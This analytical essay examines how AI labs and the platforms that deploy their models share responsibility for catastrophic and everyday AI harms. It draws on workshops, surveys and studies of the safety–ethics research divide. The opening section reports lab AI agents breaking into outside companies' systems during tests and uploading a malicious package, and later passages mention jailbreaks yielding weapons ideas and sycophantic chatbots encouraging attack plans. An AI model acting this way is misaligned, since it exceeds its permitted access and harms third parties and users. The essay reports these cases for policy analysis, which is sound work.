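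### When a lab's test reaches another company

In 2026, models also got into the systems of companies that hadn't chosen to use them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their own models had entered outside companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

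Those are the dates the public found out. They don't show when each affected company learned of the break-in, or whether the lab told it or it noticed the intruder in its own security logs. The timing matters because a company that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and look for anything the model left behind.

An affected company can't necessarily rely on a contract for a warning, since it may never have bought anything from the lab. SB 53 doesn't require the lab to notify the victim either. For a break-in that injures nobody and falls short of catastrophe, the lab would probably have to report to state authorities only if the model had deceived it in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but to the AI Office rather than the victim.

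European privacy law puts the next duty on the company that suffered the break-in, which normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out that someone has accessed its customers' personal data. A company that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't start that process until the lab tells it. If a malicious package was in a public repository, the lab may not know everyone it needs to tell.

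## Do the platform teams share the labs' concern about catastrophic risk, and should they?

When a lab's model breaks into another company, someone at that company has to realise that the intruder isn't an ordinary hacker. Staff who already take such dangers seriously are more likely to notice. It is hard to find out how many share that concern, because no published survey seems to have asked responsible AI or trust and safety staff at deployers about catastrophic risk. The closest evidence, from workshops, interviews and essays on related subjects, suggests that some of these specialists worry about weapons and loss of control, while others think such worries draw attention away from the abuse they see every day.

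### What trust and safety specialists say

The workshops that Kelley and colleagues held with 43 trust and safety specialists are the closest thing to direct evidence. They ran five six-hour sessions in Asia, Europe and North America between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants described their experience with generative AI, wrote down changes they expected in their field within a year or two, and discussed how attackers might use the technology.

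Most of the harms they raised were larger or nastier versions of what platforms already handle. A child safety specialist had seen new, almost photorealistic abuse images of a victim who is now an adult. The scam group expected that one fraudster could supervise chatbots that court many victims at once. The extremism group worried about "persona bots" that befriend and recruit people, and one participant suggested that a bot could keep a dead political leader notionally alive.

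A few concerns were closer to those on the labs' lists. One extremism specialist had jailbroken chatbots into giving ideas for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the ideas would have worked or were hard to find elsewhere, which a lab would need to know. Another participant called it inevitable that a model would make 3D-printed weapons easy to produce.

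The participant who predicted the printed weapons also admitted to thinking too much about the next few years when present harm was so apparent. A participant in the hate and harassment group complained that time and money were going into how to reach AGI instead of into "the problems that we have today". That complaint is at least partly about companies building AGI, so the speaker might well agree with an alignment researcher who wants them to slow down.

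The workshops are decent evidence that some trust and safety specialists worry about weapons, but poor evidence of how many do. The participants came from charities and universities as well as companies, and Google employees ran the sessions in Google's offices. The written exercises covered no more than the next two years, so participants had little reason to bring up a slow loss of human control over AI.

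Shulruff and Menking, in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals about their work on platforms. The interviewees wanted to protect users and online spaces, and they enjoyed the intellectual challenge. This is better evidence about platform staff themselves, but only about their motives. Someone who wants to protect a service's users can also worry about a pandemic, though a moderator with that motive probably thinks first of the users whose cases she reviews.

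Some platform staff may be less concerned about catastrophic risk than lab staff because they have never come across the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the survey wasn't about platform staff, and the lack of concern could instead explain the unfamiliarity, since people who dismiss a risk don't usually read about it.

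At least one former platform employee takes the labs' concerns very seriously. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on years in trust and safety at TikTok and the games company Rockstar. The essay lists cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control among the dangers of frontier models, alongside biased hiring software and chatbot-linked deaths. But Vykhrest now has a fellowship at a French AI safety centre, and people who make that move are unlikely to be typical of those who stay at TikTok.

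David Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an organisation that sets out best practices for the field. In *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he described AI companies as having separate frontier safety, responsible AI, and trust and safety staff (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). "I don't think that these teams are talking to each other," he said. Sullivan's role puts him in a good position to hear about this, but he gave no examples, so his claim is an informed impression.

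None of this measures how concerned platform staff are about catastrophic risk. The job advertisements from Pinterest and Spotify, which don't mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, are firmer evidence of what platforms ask their staff to do. A reviewer may worry about engineered viruses and still spend every working day on refunds because her job requires it.

### What their executives say

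Quotes from executives are much easier to find than quotes from their staff. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, collected statements from the heads of large technology companies, mostly from 2016 to 2024. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

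Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave two rather different answers within a few months. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and wanted to start with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge. In June he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". The answers can be reconciled, since the first is about losing control of AI and the second is about AGI arriving, but someone who read only one interview would have misunderstood his position.

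The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, compared companies' public statements up to November 2025. It found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks, while Google's own leaders did not and Meta's rarely did. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be "missing out", though he had acknowledged on American television in 2023 that humanity might lose control of the technology.

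These statements don't show what employees think. Executives speak to investors, customers and legislators, and have reasons to sound confident. The contrast between Google and DeepMind suggests that even the leaders of one company may not share one opinion. The quotations are also old for this field, and most were about much weaker models than today's. Neither collection covers a platform that mainly rents its models, such as Airbnb or Spotify, so they can't show whether the deployers with the least contact with frontier research share the labs' concern.

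### Two maps of the research

Responsible AI staff often draw on the academic field of AI ethics, while alignment researchers belong to the field of AI safety. If the two fields ignore each other, people trained in them might do the same in their jobs. Two papers have measured the split between the fields: *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

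| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 3,555, about half from each field, up to July 2025 |
| How they found them | Keywords, then a language model to remove irrelevant papers | Two ethics conferences; an existing safety collection, plus papers from 35 labs and researchers |
| What they measured | Who writes papers with whom | Whether a paper discusses the other field and combines its ideas with its own |
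| Main result | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field | 95.4% of papers are "disengaged" from the other field |

Both headline figures exaggerate the split. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, based on keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics authors had 68.2%. These two figures match the overall figure of 83.1% exactly if every collaboration involving a mixed author is left out of the calculation. The 83.1% therefore seems to cover only the half of the network where a split was most likely.

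Their other measurements suggest a real but modest gap between the two fields. Following co-author links for five steps from a safety author reaches 16.9% of ethics authors, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. They also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure is 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

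Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model give each safety or ethics paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two. Papers with low scores on both counted as disengaged. That isn't necessarily a fault, since someone writing about an obscure bug in robot training has little reason to bring up racial bias. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers at least mentioned the other field.

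The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. They at first agreed with the model only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Ethics and safety researchers study several of the same problems. Both want to understand opaque models, although ethics researchers tend to ask whether someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while safety researchers trace the model's internal calculations. Both distrust popular benchmarks, study jailbreaks, and try to teach models human values. Among the 59 papers that seriously combined the fields, 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with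 making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

Two of the gaps matter for companies that use AI. One is the need to test safeguards such as toxicity filters for fairness as well as strength. The other is that many AI agents built from the same components may fail in the same way at the same time. A travel company testing its own assistant couldn't discover that ten thousand other companies had the same weakness. Of the papers that engaged with the other field, only six looked at the safety of many systems together.

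Authorship is weak evidence about teams inside companies. Few moderators or product reviewers publish at machine-learning conferences, and companies keep most product reviews confidential. Co-authorship also doesn't reliably show which teams work together, since colleagues who argue over every launch may never write a paper together, and co-authors may work in departments that never meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that understanding the two communities would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists, which they didn't attempt.

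### The quarrel over distant risks

The dispute between the fields is partly about money and attention. The ethics side's main complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that spending limited talent and funding on unlikely future disasters leaves less for people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on (the "scoping argument").

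Open hostility is rare in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers that rejected the other side's framing of the problem entirely. The ethics papers objected, for example, that worrying about losing control of AI assumes AI works better than it often does. That objection was reasonable for many systems in 2022, but it is much harder to defend now that models have broken into real companies during tests, although plenty of the software that screens job applicants still doesn't work very well.

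Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the fields should be one. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Someone who cleans up that text, or trains the model to refuse, may be working on both problems.

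Their definition answers part of the distraction argument, because some work addresses both present and future harm. They also have a reply to people who care only about catastrophe. If "safety" covers only future disasters, a company can talk about it constantly while resisting rules that would help people today. Researchers also learn faster from systems they can test now than from ones that don't exist yet.

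But a shared definition of safety doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Training a model to refuse bomb-making questions won't stop it from ranking women lower for jobs, and a bias audit won't reveal whether an agent would sabotage its developer. A company could also use the broad definition to justify skipping weapons tests, by counting its fairness reviews as "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, which is a sensible rule, but the two sides disagree about how much harm each project would prevent.

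The distraction argument is weakest when applied to platforms. Content review at Pinterest competes for money with new features and advertising tools, not with research on superintelligence. In the interviews about influence, many people described being overruled to meet a launch date. The argument is stronger for charities and governments, which may have to choose between funding a bias audit and funding an alignment lab.

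### Whose job is it?

The strongest argument for leaving catastrophic risk to the labs is that they can do more about it. Testing a model for weapons risks requires specialists, a version of the model without its usual protections, and a secure place to run it. The hypothetical travel company has none of these. When the lab fixes a problem, all its customers benefit, but a person whose dangerous question is blocked by the travel company can ask another chatbot.

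Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. For nearly all the risks, the experts rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and they gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them at most moderate responsibility.

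From these ratings, Saeri and colleagues conclude that deployers' efforts against the most severe harms would "come too late or operate at too small a scale". This is their own interpretation, which the experts did not vote on. The conclusion is probably right when someone uses a model to design a virus, because the person may already have the answer by the time a deployer notices.

Iyer, who worked at Meta and now leads an institute on the psychology of technology, prefers to deal with problems as early as possible in a model's development, which means starting with the developer. Training a finished model not to show a dangerous ability may leave the ability in place, he said, and someone else can undo the training.

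A platform that ran its own weapons detector would struggle to find a real threat among the false alarms. The travel company's assistant handles about 1.8 billion chats a year. Suppose one of them comes from a person seriously planning a biological attack, and its detector wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless chats. The company's reviewers would receive about 18,000 false alarms a year and would lack the training to pick out the real case. Assigning one person to this would take a fifth of a five-person team's capacity.

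There are three good arguments on the other side, and the travel company is a weak example for all of them.

A lab may see the text of a request, but the platform also sees how the person uses the product, for example that they opened forty accounts last week, paid with stolen cards and asked for a refund each time. This helps against fraud and hacking. It helps less with requests about weapons, because a travel site gets hardly any and wouldn't recognise most of them. It therefore makes sense for the platform to pass alarming requests to the lab, which can judge them against those it has seen from thousands of customers. A platform running an open-weight model on its own servers needs another source of expert help.

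Deployers also decide what a model can access. The lab tests the model with its own tools, but the deployer connects it to payment systems, private records and other software. An agent with an administrator's password could do serious damage, whether because a criminal has tricked it or because it is pursuing the wrong goals. Restricting its permissions also protects against ordinary fraud, so an engineer has reason to do it regardless of their views on superintelligence.

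A wrong refund is still not a catastrophe, and this argument matters more for some businesses than for others. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and hotels and restaurants among the least. A bank that lets AI agents move money, or a company that sells custom DNA, therefore has a much stronger reason to think about large-scale harm than Booking.com does. At least one large company outside the AI industry thought the question worth funding. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though it had no influence on the results.

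The third argument is that deployers can choose their supplier. Before signing a contract, the travel company could ask the lab which capability thresholds the model has reached, who has tested it, and whether the lab would notify the company if one of its models escaped its control. Asking takes a day or two and doesn't require a weapons expert. One small customer has little bargaining power, and companies may choose a cheaper model anyway, as Airbnb's heavy use of Qwen suggests. But a lab would find it harder to ignore the same questions from its twenty largest customers.

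This matters more because competition discourages the labs from slowing down, which even Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, though they give deployers such a small part. Their experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 12% if they take practical, affordable precautions. These figures are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, and a loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as does a million deaths. Still, anyone who accepts even the lower figure shouldn't want to rely on the developer alone to prevent one.

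Platform staff don't have to be as alarmed about catastrophic risk as the labs are, but they do need to recognise when their own decisions change that risk. This happens when the company retrains a model, downloads one that nobody else monitors, or gives an agent more power. Most platform staff shouldn't run biological tests, but a responsible AI team could learn to spot these cases in a few days of training, and someone on it should know whom to call.

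### What labs can learn from platforms

The labs also need to learn from the platform teams. Self-harm is the clearest case, because platforms had dealt with users in distress for many years before families sued over the deaths of people who had confided in a chatbot.

When people compare two answers during training, they often prefer the one that agrees with them. A model trained on those preferences learns to flatter, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a user says that life is hopeless, the model may sympathise and agree, and keep agreeing over hundreds of messages. The conversation can become dangerous even if no single message breaks a rule. This is a small, present-day version of the alignment problem, because the company has rewarded what its raters liked instead of what was good for the user.

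Social networks made a similar mistake when they assumed that a product becomes more valuable the more people use it, a belief Iyer calls the "original sin" of social media. In surveys, people say they use these products too much. Iyer worries that an AI company that earns money from attention will end up with a chatbot that compliments people more and pretends to be their friend. The remedy is to help users do what they came for and then let them leave. A lab preparing to go public may find that advice harder to follow than a rule against giving weapons instructions.

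Sycophancy can also put other people in danger. An extremism specialist told Kelley and colleagues about users who had described a planned attack to supportive chatbots and been told something like "follow your dreams". Nobody had built these bots to radicalise anyone. A lab that assigns flattery to its wellbeing team and violent attacks to its misuse team could overlook the connection between the two.

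Platforms have also learned how misleading their own statistics can be. Iyer recalled that Meta, when he worked there, could get its hate speech figures quite low by removing whatever fit its own definition of hate speech. People were still hurt by things the definition didn't cover. "Nice sweater" can be a compliment or part of months of bullying, and no classifier can tell which from the words alone. Iyer would ask users whether someone had bullied them.

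Labs could do the same by asking people whether a chatbot had made them feel worse or kept them talking longer than they wanted. OpenAI's count of conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning is useful, but it misses people who never say it outright. Surveys would miss some harm too, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be delighted with it, and those who suffered the worst harm may not be able to answer. A lab would need both counts and surveys, and preferably interviews with families and therapists.

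The share of ChatGPT's use that goes to companionship doesn't show how many people are affected. On the podcast, host Kevin Frazier cited an OpenAI study that put that share at 1.9%, and Iyer replied that 1.9% of 700 million people is still a lot. It would be about 13 million. But a small group of people who talk to the chatbot all night could account for most of that use, in which case fewer people would be affected, and each of them more seriously.

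Platforms eventually found that changing the design often works better than judging each message. To reduce unwanted contact, they limited how many strangers a new account could message and made some profiles private by default. A chatbot could similarly stop claiming to have feelings for a teenager, or suggest a break after several hours. Iyer noted that a person who hears enough alarming questions will get help from someone else, while the chatbots of 2025 mostly continued the conversation. Trust and safety teams have long had procedures for handing urgent cases to a human.

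Vykhrest wants labs to put mental health professionals on the teams that build AI companions, instead of inviting them to a test shortly before launch. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it placed Andrea Vallone, who had studied how chatbots should respond to distressed users, on its alignment team. Vykhrest also regrets how long platforms took to work together. They set up their shared database of terrorist material only after years of Islamic State propaganda. AI companies could start sharing information about new jailbreaks and early signs of harm before a disaster forces them to.

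Rules may stop fitting as products change. Sullivan gave the example of the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law aimed mainly at social media. Even if Congress had passed it a year or two earlier, he said, it might not have dealt with children and chatbots. He fears that legislators will write a checklist and companies will do no more than complete it. Iyer agreed that the evidence would change, but thought it was already good enough to set some limits for children.

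Vykhrest advises labs to expect unintended consequences, detect them quickly and learn from them. Moderators improved their handling of scams this way, and it is a good way to improve a chatbot's response to someone who is lonely, though the consequences are terrible when the first sign of a fault is a death. Like OpenAI's iterative deployment, this approach has a weakness when the risk is an engineered pandemic, because it relies on learning from failures.
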